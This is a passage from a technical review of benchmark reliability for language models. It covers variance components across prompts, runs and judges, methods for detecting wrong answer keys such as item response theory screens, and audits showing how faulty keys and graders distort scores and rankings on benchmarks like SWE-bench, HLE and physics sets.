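where $\sigma^2_{MJ}$ is the model-by-judge component. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated this limit for its 42 systems, whose answers the judges scored from 0 to 5. With six current models as judges, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench, 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.92 on Arena-Hard. Adding three more judges, including an old model and a deliberately weak one, lowered the MT-Bench limit to 0.60. To reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench items, an evaluator would need five judges drawn from the current six, or 25 drawn from a population like all nine. A reliability figure for a judged benchmark therefore needs a description of the judges as well as of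 the model pool.

Improving the instructions can cost less than adding judges. On matched MT-Bench items, the benchmark's own grading template, with a ten-point scale and some reference answers, raised the single-judge limit from 0.62 to 0.80. In a separate test with 11 systems, asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.99. Because this method introduces the bias towards the first answer, each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

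More judges can also make a ranking more repeatable without making it much more accurate. On a set of summaries that experts had graded, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Kendall's correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stopped improving well before the largest combination of judges and items. The remaining disagreement probably reflects preferences that the judges share and some error in the experts' own ranking.

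### Applying the method to a leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied generalizability theory to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models on six benchmarks. They had one score per model on each benchmark, so they couldn't vary the prompt or repeat the runs. Instead they divided the variance among features recorded on the leaderboard:

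| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment (such as chat-tuned or merged from other models) | 1.9% |
| Two- and three-way combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Everything else | 15.0% |

The largest share comes from some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't affect the ranking because every model took all six. The contributor's share is harder to classify because it includes differences in training data and tuning. Someone choosing a model wants the measurement to include those differences, but they are noise for someone asking which architecture is best. Similarly, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* treats how well a model works with a particular scaffold as signal when choosing a complete system and as error when ranking models across scaffolds.

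Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general ability for each model from its answers on all six benchmarks. The new ranking correlated with the official one at 0.86, but only one model from the official top 1% was also in the new top 1%. They conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise. But some of the change must have another cause, because general ability leaves out skills that only one benchmark measures. A model that is exceptionally good at following instructions would drop in the new ranking even if its official score contained no error.

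### Components that a design without repeats can't separate

The 15% that Hardy and colleagues left unexplained mixes run noise with the four-way combination of benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment. In any crossed design with one result per cell, the highest-order combination can't be separated from run noise. For example, if every model answers every item once, an unexpected pass could mean that the item suits the model or that the model was lucky.

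In the design study above, an evaluator with one run per item would see a single component of 0.07 instead of separate components of 0.02 and 0.05. The reliability calculated for that design would be the same, because averaging over the 500 items divides both parts by 500. But the evaluator couldn't predict how much five runs per item would help, because extra runs reduce only the run part. Running even some of the items twice would make it possible to separate the two parts.

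Using only one prompt causes a worse problem, because the model-by-prompt component then becomes part of the apparent differences between models. The evaluator would estimate a model component of 0.0018 instead of 0.0016 and would count no prompt error. Reliability would appear to be 0.93, but the correct figure for a claim about other prompts is 0.82. Five runs of that prompt would raise the apparent figure to 0.97 and the correct one only to 0.86. Using only one judge likewise mixes the model-by-judge component into the apparent differences between models.

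Variance estimates from a few prompts or models are also imprecise. The estimate for a small component can even be negative, in which case analysts usually report it as zero. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the confidence interval for the variance between the 42 systems was wider than the estimate. The smallest gap that would count as significant doesn't depend on that variance, and its confidence interval extended only about 7% either side of the estimate. For the design study's original 500 items, that gap is 5.1 points, and with five prompts it is 2.8 points.

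## Finding wrong answer keys

Repeating a test with more runs, prompts or judges can't reveal a mistake in the answer key, because the key stays the same each time. Someone has to check the items directly. Checking them all takes a lot of work, so auditors usually check only some, and how they choose those items determines what they can conclude about the rest.

### What counts as a wrong key

A key is wrong if the official answer is incorrect, or if a competent person could defend a different one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives examples of both. One question from GSM8K asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The official answer is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options. Another question asks for the price of a carriage ride with three paid hours, where the first costs $15 and each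 later hour is "twice the cost". The total is $75 if both later hours cost $30, and $105 if the price keeps doubling. The key accepts only $75, but most models choose $105. In some multiple-choice versions of MATH problems, two options give the same answer in different notation, but only one counts as correct.

In a coding task, the tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the description covers one fault in a function while the tests check for three. Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found tests that check so little of the requested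 feature that incomplete solutions can pass. It also found prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour.

Some audits also count faults in the grading software. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that a GSM8K grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had a fault, and 93% of those faults were in the grading. Fixing these grading faults means changing the software, because the answer key is correct. A published rate of "invalid questions" therefore depends heavily on which faults the auditors counted.

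### Re-solving a random sample

If experts solve a random sample of items from scratch, the share of wrong keys they find estimates the whole benchmark's error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate how precise such estimates are. If 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 gives about 2.75. They recommend exact confidence intervals for rates this close to zero.

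Even a sample with no errors leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose experts re-solve 100 of the benchmark's 500 items and find every key correct. The exact 95% interval for the number of wrong keys in the whole benchmark still extends to 16, which is more than the ten-item gap between A and B.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications on datasets with human labels reported an estimated error rate. The median sample used for these estimates was 200 items, and almost all the resulting intervals were very wide.

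Someone who only needs to know whether the error rate is acceptable can check fewer items than someone estimating the rate. They can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. In its most efficient version, they check items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. On a set of film reviews with a known error rate of 2%, Klie and colleagues needed about 155 checks on average. Estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points would have taken 260 to 501 checks, depending on the rate they assumed in advance.

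However, random sampling is a slow way to repair a benchmark, because checking 100 of 500 items finds, on average, a fifth of the wrong answer keys.

### Reviewing the items that strong models fail

Experts find more faults per hour if they start with the items that strong models fail. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). That means at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, and the true figure could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

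This method also misses faults that help a model. If a model's wrong answer matches the key, or the tests accept its incomplete solution, it passes and nobody reviews the item. Suppose faulty keys gave A ten undeserved failures and ten undeserved passes. Correcting all 20 would leave its score at 80%, but correcting only the failures would raise it to 82%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients whose two results differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts usually advise against this because it gives biased estimates.

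The audit of SWE-Bench Pro also concentrated on suspicious tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their prompts, tests and models' attempts. Engineers judged 249 of these to be broken, while AI agents and a researcher counted 200 in a separate review. From these counts, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The estimate assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks contain few faults, an assumption OpenAI could have tested by reviewing a random sample of them.

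### Statistical screens

A statistical screen uses models' results to rank items by how suspicious they look, and people then review the top of the list. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied a screen called confident learning to ten datasets of images, text and sound. A classifier first estimates the probability of each possible label for every item, without having trained on that item. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often each class gets each wrong label, such as tigers labelled as cheetahs, and hence the total number of errors. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the probability of another label most exceeds that of the official one.

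Crowdworkers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors they checked. In ImageNet, a large image dataset, they confirmed errors in 6% of the 50,000 images. Experts then examined 1,000 images that the screen had not flagged, one from each class, and found errors in 16% of them. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the error rate to about 20%. By that estimate, the original list contained less than a third of the errors. In more than half of the errors found in unflagged images, two labels both applied, so the error rate also depends on whether such cases count as errors.

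Confident learning relies on each label meaning the same thing throughout a dataset, as "tiger" does. In a multiple-choice benchmark, option B means something different in every question, so methods for finding wrong answer keys in language-model benchmarks usually work from the response matrix instead.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's total score captures its ability. If so, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass the others, and every item should correlate positively with the total. An item that doesn't is suspicious. For example, one request in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asked for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models did better on this item if they missed the slang and wrote about actual birds.

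The study used three statistics: a question's correlation with the total score, its average correlation with the other questions, and a scalability coefficient that compares those associations with what chance would produce. It tested them on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which an earlier human review had found faulty. All three flagged faulty questions faster than simpler measures of disagreement between models, but each missed some that the others flagged. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

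An item with a correct key can still fail these checks if it tests a different skill from the rest. In a pool full of models that favour one answer, like the two that Luo and colleagues found on Web of Lies, items correctly keyed "Yes" would correlate negatively with items correctly keyed "No".

### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Land and Bikel look for a more specific pattern, in which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. This suggests that the key is wrong, because stronger models are more likely to find the true answer and so should match a correct key more often.

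Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three (GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K) contain factual questions. The other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) ask a model to choose the best of several answers to a request. Land and Bikel excluded near-duplicate models, so no two models' results correlated at 0.8 or more. They also removed 137 items whose most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the models that write answers agreed, which left 19,164 items.

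They used the four-parameter form of item response theory, in which an item's pass rate moves from $c$ at very low ability to $d$ at very high ability. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly did better. This keeps most of the wrong keys from distorting the ability scale.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and fit two curves to each item. One has $d = 1$, so it rises towards 100%, and the other has $d = 0$, so it falls towards zero. The other three parameters can vary in both.
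3. Compare how well the two curves fit:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

$\ell$ is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to each model's actual result, averaged over the models. A positive $\Delta\ell$ means the falling curve fits better, which suggests that the answer key is wrong.

Suppose five models have an ability of −1 and five have an ability of 1. Four of the weak models pass an item, but only one of the strong ones does. A falling curve can match the 80% and 20% pass rates exactly, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.50. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 50%, which gives −0.69, so $\Delta\ell$ is 0.19. If one weak model and four strong ones had passed, $\Delta\ell$ would be −0.19. If the item is so hard that both groups pass equally rarely, both curves fit best when flat, so $\Delta\ell$ is zero.

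Fitting one curve per item and looking for a low $d$ would be simpler, but it would hardly rank the 12,357 items whose fitted $d$ was above 0.999. The fitting procedure can also return a poor solution. For one item with a wrong key, it returned a $d$ of 0.73, although a curve falling to zero fitted better.

The table shows how many of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys under each way of ranking them:

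| Items ranked by | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Contrast between the two curves ($\Delta\ell$) | 95.0% |
| Share of the ten strongest models that reject the key | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four fitted parameters | 90.0% |
| Low correlation with scores on the other items | 88.0% |
| Low fitted $d$ | 87.0% |
| Share of all models that reject the key | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in the two-parameter model | 72.5% |

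The new method beats counting the ten strongest models' votes by only seven items in 200, but its advantage is clearer further down the ranking. Average precision, which accounts for the position of every wrong key in the list, was 0.84 for the new method and 0.76 for the vote count. The new method also needs a fairly large pool of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better.

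The flagged items had three common kinds of fault:

- Mechanical labelling rules caused the most errors. RM-Bench tests whether models prefer style to substance by pairing a short good answer with a longer flawed one. Some of the "good" answers were too short to be useful. One request was for a program, and the officially better answer was a single sentence restating the request.
- Other errors came from older benchmarks. One question asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The right answer is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question, and JudgeBench inherited the mistake.
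- Some items had no single best answer, because the wording was ambiguous or two options were equivalent. These were more common lower in the ranking, which explains much of the drop in precision there.

### What the 95% figure measures

These percentages rely on reference labels from the model GPT-5.4. For each item, it read up to three models' arguments for the official answer and up to three for the leading alternative, then labelled the key wrong, correct or subjective (both answers were acceptable). The 95% figure excludes the subjective items. If they are counted as faults, 81% of the 874 items flagged by a positive $\Delta\ell$ were faulty, compared with 3% of the rest. That is about 710 faults among the flagged items and about 550 among the rest, so by GPT-5.4's labels the screen found only a little over half of the faults.

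GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the pool hardly changed the ranking. More seriously, it may share the other strong models' misconceptions. If so, those models reject a correct key, the item gets a positive $\Delta\ell$, and GPT-5.4 confirms the supposed fault. The 95% could therefore be higher than the rate that independent experts would confirm. Shared misconceptions matter much more on expert questions than on the question about apples, where anyone can check the arithmetic. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 also erred in the other direction, sometimes accepting a key when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

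Land and Bikel treated all of GPQA's keys as correct because experts wrote the questions and others checked them, but the screen still flagged six of the 165 items. On these six, weak models seemed to guess while strong models converged on the same plausible wrong option, so accuracy fell as model ability rose, as it does when a key is wrong. Some of the six keys may be wrong, but the response matrix isn't enough to tell.

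### Errors that models share

If two models fail a four-option question independently and at random, they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially when both are accurate overall. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two of the models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the results between questions.

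*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A screen that flags items where strong models agree on an answer other than the key is less precise on harder benchmarks, because the models share more errors there. Suppose 40 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the models agree on the true answer for 32 of those items. If they also agree on a wrong answer for 3% of the 960 items with correct keys, the screen flags about 61 items, and about half of those have wrong keys. If they do so for 10%, it flags 128, and only a quarter have wrong keys. Precision measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on difficult ones.

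Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 MMStar questions where their models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and they describe these questions as candidates for human review. Their software had initially filled in some of the models' answers from the key, and fixing that bug increased the number of candidates elevenfold.

A wrong key can also go undetected if it contains a mistake that most models make, because they pass the item and it looks sound. The same can happen if every model disagrees with the key, because the item then doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel had removed 27 items that every model failed before fitting the curves. When they checked these by hand, they judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other five subjective.

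Language models can also look for faults by reading the tasks directly. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the best single model found 13 of 24 known faults in a benchmark for AI agents, and five models together found 20. Using several models therefore helps, but they can all miss the same fault.

### Checking keys without seeing the models' answers

People who review suspicious items should reach their own answers before seeing the models'. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of model suggestions on 410 people labelling text. People who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's and were more confident, but they worked no faster. Models also scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people who saw no suggestions. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller on questions with a checkable answer. But if reviewers adopt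 an answer because strong models agree on it, an error the models share can enter the new answer key, and the "corrected" benchmark will score that error as right.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics from text, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made a first judgment. OpenAI's engineers likewise judged each SWE-Bench Pro task from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. For questions with short answers, reviewers can also solve the problem before seeing the official answer, so that it doesn't influence them either.

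Reviewers also shouldn't know which items the screen flagged. Mixing in random unflagged items hides the flags and provides a baseline. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) screened HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers, and an adjudicating model marked 31.5% of the flagged entries and 18.4% of the random ones as faulty. The screen was therefore much less selective than the first figure alone suggests.

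The random items also let reviewers estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark. Suppose a screen flags 50 of 500 items, and reviewers find 30 wrong keys among them and four more in a random sample of 100 from the other 450. The estimated total is 30 + 450 × 0.04, or 48 wrong keys. An exact 95% interval for four in 100 runs from about 1% to 10%, so the total could be anywhere from about 35 to 75, of which the reviewers have found 34.

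## What wrong answer keys do to scores and rankings

A benchmark with 48 wrong answer keys among 500 items can still rank every model correctly, or it can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. The result depends on how often each model gives the wrong answers that the keys count as correct.

### How wrong keys change a score

Let $e$ be the share of items with wrong keys, and call the other items sound. Let $t$ be the share of sound items that a model gets right, and $w$ the share of wrongly keyed items on which it gives the answer in the key. Its observed score is

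$$S = (1-e)\,t + e\,w$$

If 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys, a model that answers 97% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong key will get 912 items marked correct, a score of 91.2%. Wrong keys account for 60 (68%) of its 88 apparent errors, so its true error rate is about a third of what the score suggests.

Because of wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would also score only 94% here. Any higher score must include credit for some wrong answers or, if a question is ambiguous, for one of several acceptable answers.

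For two models, the observed gap is

$$S_A - S_B = (1-e)(t_A - t_B) + e\,(w_A - w_B)$$

If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the last term is zero and the gap shrinks by 6%, so a 2-point lead becomes 1.9 points. The order can reverse only if the weaker model matches more of the wrong keys. Suppose A's accuracy on the sound items is 1 percentage point higher than B's, a difference of about nine items. B overtakes A if it matches at least ten more of the 60 wrong keys than A does. To overcome a 5-point lead, B would have to match at least 48 more, which is very unlikely, so wrong keys mainly threaten the order of models that are already close.

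A model can match a wrong key by guessing, by making the same mistake as the question writer, or by training on the key. On a four-option question, a model that guesses will match the wrong key a quarter of the time, while a model that answers correctly never will, so guessing narrows the gap between weak and strong models.

A reliability coefficient can't show whether wrong keys have distorted scores and rankings, because wrong keys can leave it unchanged or even raise it. Suppose the models' stable scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement error has one of 1.5 points, which gives a reliability of 0.88. If half the models, regardless of ability, then match all 60 wrong keys because those answers were in their training data, each of them gains 6 points and reliability rises to 0.92. But only 59% of the variance in scores now comes from differences in ability on the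 sound items.

### Early audits

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) was one of the first attempts to measure the problem in a major language-model benchmark. Annotators labelled the errors in a subset of MMLU, called MMLU-Redux, by hand, checking questions against their original sources where they could find them. The researchers then re-evaluated models on this subset. They also tried to correct MMLU automatically, but this was difficult even when the type of error was known.

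In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions on which a perfect score should be possible. They inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faults in the questions or keys.

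Models can pass a question even when it is faulty. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions from a sample of 300 in GSM8K and corrected one more, which is 9% of the sample (although their text gives an error rate of 5%). Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K at the time. If they did equally well on this sample, they must have passed at least 12 of the 27 faulty questions. Most of the 27 were badly written rather than wrongly keyed, and a model can often guess what the writer meant.

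The cleaned benchmarks also exposed real failures that people had been dismissing as label noise. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

### Coding tasks that should be impossible

OpenAI counted 82 seriously faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the benchmark looked nearly saturated, meaning that models were passing almost every task they could.

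But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing. Those 31 tasks added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months.

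A score of 80.9% is therefore hard to interpret. If only those 82 tasks are faulty and a model passed none of them, it solved 97% of the sound tasks. If it passed 31 of them, it solved only 89%. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix or precise details of the description for some tasks. Since models may remember different tasks, $w$ probably differs between them, which is the condition for a false ranking.

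The same reasoning shows that models pass many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers judged 34.1% of its tasks to be broken, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. The main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests were too lenient. A model that passed all of these and every sound task would score only 75.3%. To reach 80.3%, it would have to pass some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading, either by guessing the hidden requirements or by remembering them. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

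### Six physics benchmarks

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. In four of the benchmarks, they reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of a separate run. They attributed 143 of these failures to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. The researchers then removed those 143 questions and retested the models with a better grader.

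On the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired the faulty ones where possible. The table shows average accuracy before and after the corrections, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
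| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

Gemini led on PHYBench and UGPhysics before the corrections, and GPT-5.6-Sol led afterwards. But the new leads are too small to establish which model is better, at about a quarter of a question on PHYBench and one question on UGPhysics. Gemini's original 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol on PHYBench was the result of grading errors, which accounted for 40 of the 56 failures that the physicists reviewed. In one case, the grader rejected $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ even though it equals the key's answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

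On the first three benchmarks, which draw on existing exercises and exams, the corrected scores are all between 84% and 95%, which leaves little room to measure further progress. On HLE-Physics and CritPt, the corrections widened the gaps between models. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini grew from 6.3 to 13.8 points on HLE-Physics and from 14.6 to 32.9 on CritPt. The formula predicts a similar change for HLE-Physics, where 43% of the questions are faulty. If no answers matched the wrong keys, a true gap of 13.8 points would appear as 7.9.

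The selection of questions favours GPT-5.6-Sol on the first four benchmarks. A faulty question stayed in the test if GPT-5.6-Sol had passed it, even if another model's correct answer to it had been marked wrong. On HLE-Physics, removing questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed could have raised its score from 47% to as much as 82% without any new passes. Removing them is right if they are faulty, but it may also have helped widen the model's lead over Fable 5 from 0.3 to 3.0 points. The reviewers had also seen the model's answers and an AI-written preliminary review. When two people reviewed the same question, they disagreed about the source of the error 29% of the time, and a third person decided.

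CMT-Benchmark doesn't have this selection problem, because experts reviewed all 50 questions. They found 30 of them faulty, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose by 26 points after the repairs. The result for CritPt is harder to assess because its official solutions aren't public. The experts derived their own and covered only 56 of the 70 challenges. Graded against the experts' solutions, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% before they repaired any questions, so most of its gain came from the change of answer key.

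GPT-5.6-Sol made real errors here too, even after the corrections. On 45 of the 462 corrected questions, it gave an accepted answer in at most one of four attempts. On one of these, it found the three numbers it needed (48, 16 and 128) every time, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam vary widely, partly because auditors count different faults. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit in which FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, compared answers in those subjects with published research. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two organizers, later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an incorrect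 or physically impossible answer. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of 202 physics questions, but they also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as faults.

The largest audit covered all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used experts and repeated attempts by several models to check each one. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The table shows accuracy before and after the corrections, in percent, on all the text-only questions and on those where the question or the answer changed:

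| Model | All text-only questions | Questions with a scoring change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

The corrections didn't change the models' order on the full set, except to break a tie. The gaps mostly narrowed, and Gemini's lead over DeepSeek fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. Before the corrections, Gemini passed 19% of the faulty questions and DeepSeek only 8%. Judging by the size of the score changes, these questions make up about 26% of the set, so that difference in pass rates accounted for about 3 points of Gemini's original lead. Some of those passes may have been deserved, because a badly worded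 question can still have the right answer in its key.

The models also did surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Grok passed 43% of them but only about 24% of the others. One possible reason is that the repairs relied partly on models' answers, which could have moved the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Another is that these questions were never very hard, and models had failed them only because the keys were wrong.

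### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

That second explanation fits how the benchmark was made. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept *Humanity's Last Exam* difficult by selecting questions that leading models failed. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the effect of such a filter as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

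Here $\pi$ is the share of candidate items with wrong keys, $c$ is the share of wrongly keyed items that survive the filter, $f$ is the share of all items that survive, and $\theta$ is the share of surviving items with wrong keys.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails raises the share with wrong keys, and filtering with a better model raises it further unless people check the remaining questions. Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model fails 48 of the wrongly keyed questions and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Keeping those failures gives a benchmark of 238 questions, 20% of them with wrong keys. If a stronger model also failed 48 wrongly keyed questions but only 48 sound ones, half of the resulting 96 questions would have wrong keys. For the same reason, a "hard subset" made from the 88 failures in the earlier example would have wrong keys on 68%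 of its questions.

Guo measured this with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two groups of people had relabelled independently. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one family got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. About 21% of all mislabelled images fell into this group, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what the builder of a hard benchmark would want.

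Guo also found that each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The increase can be steeper when the filtering models are very accurate. In CIFAR-10, a simpler image dataset, only 0.8% of all labels were wrong, but about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest filters were mislabelled.

Benchmarks built from images that a model misclassified differ in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all of 324 crops. In the half that came from ImageNet, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers, even though the benchmark's builders had removed 2,280 doubtful images. ImageNet-A also started from images that a model had misclassified, but about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. After the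 filtering, people had picked out clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors.

Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard had two opposite effects on scores. When Guo accepted only the classes that people had found in each image, 26% of the best model's original errors became passes, but 13% of its original passes became errors. Its score rose by just 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. When Guo also accepted the old labels, the score rose by 8 points instead, because the model kept its undeserved passes.

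A benchmark can still be hard after its wrong labels are removed. Guo tested 36 other models on images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed. These models averaged 22% on the whole set and 44% on the 444 images whose labels both relabellings had confirmed.

### When corrections change the order of models

Corrections usually change scores more than they change rankings. After the strict correction of ImageNet-Hard, the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.93 with the original, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

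A wrong answer key can substantially change the gaps between models' scores when the models answer the faulty items differently. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules, such as tax instructions. In RuleArena Tax, the program that calculated the answers had ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Fixing it changed 27 of the 300 answers. They then re-marked the models' existing responses, so random variation between runs could not affect the comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15 passes, GPT-6 Luna gained 20, and Gemma 4 31B gained 25. Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 cases to 4, but the order of the three models stayed the same.

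If Xiao and Cai had removed the 27 cases instead of repairing them, Haiku's lead would have stayed at about 13. Gemma was right on nearly all of those cases, and removing them would have discarded that evidence. Repairing an item is therefore better than removing it when it has a defensible correct answer.

Faults in the scoring software produced larger changes. On a set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. It also rejected zero whenever zero was the correct answer. Fixing both faults raised the three models from 8 or 9 passes to between 87 and 91, and Luna went from first to last. But Luna had led by one answer and ended four behind the leader, so neither order is good evidence about which model is best. On ConditionalQA, the scorer left out questions when a model returned no readable answer. Haiku led Gemma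 by 0.6 points under that rule, and counting those questions as failures increased the lead to 11.4 points.

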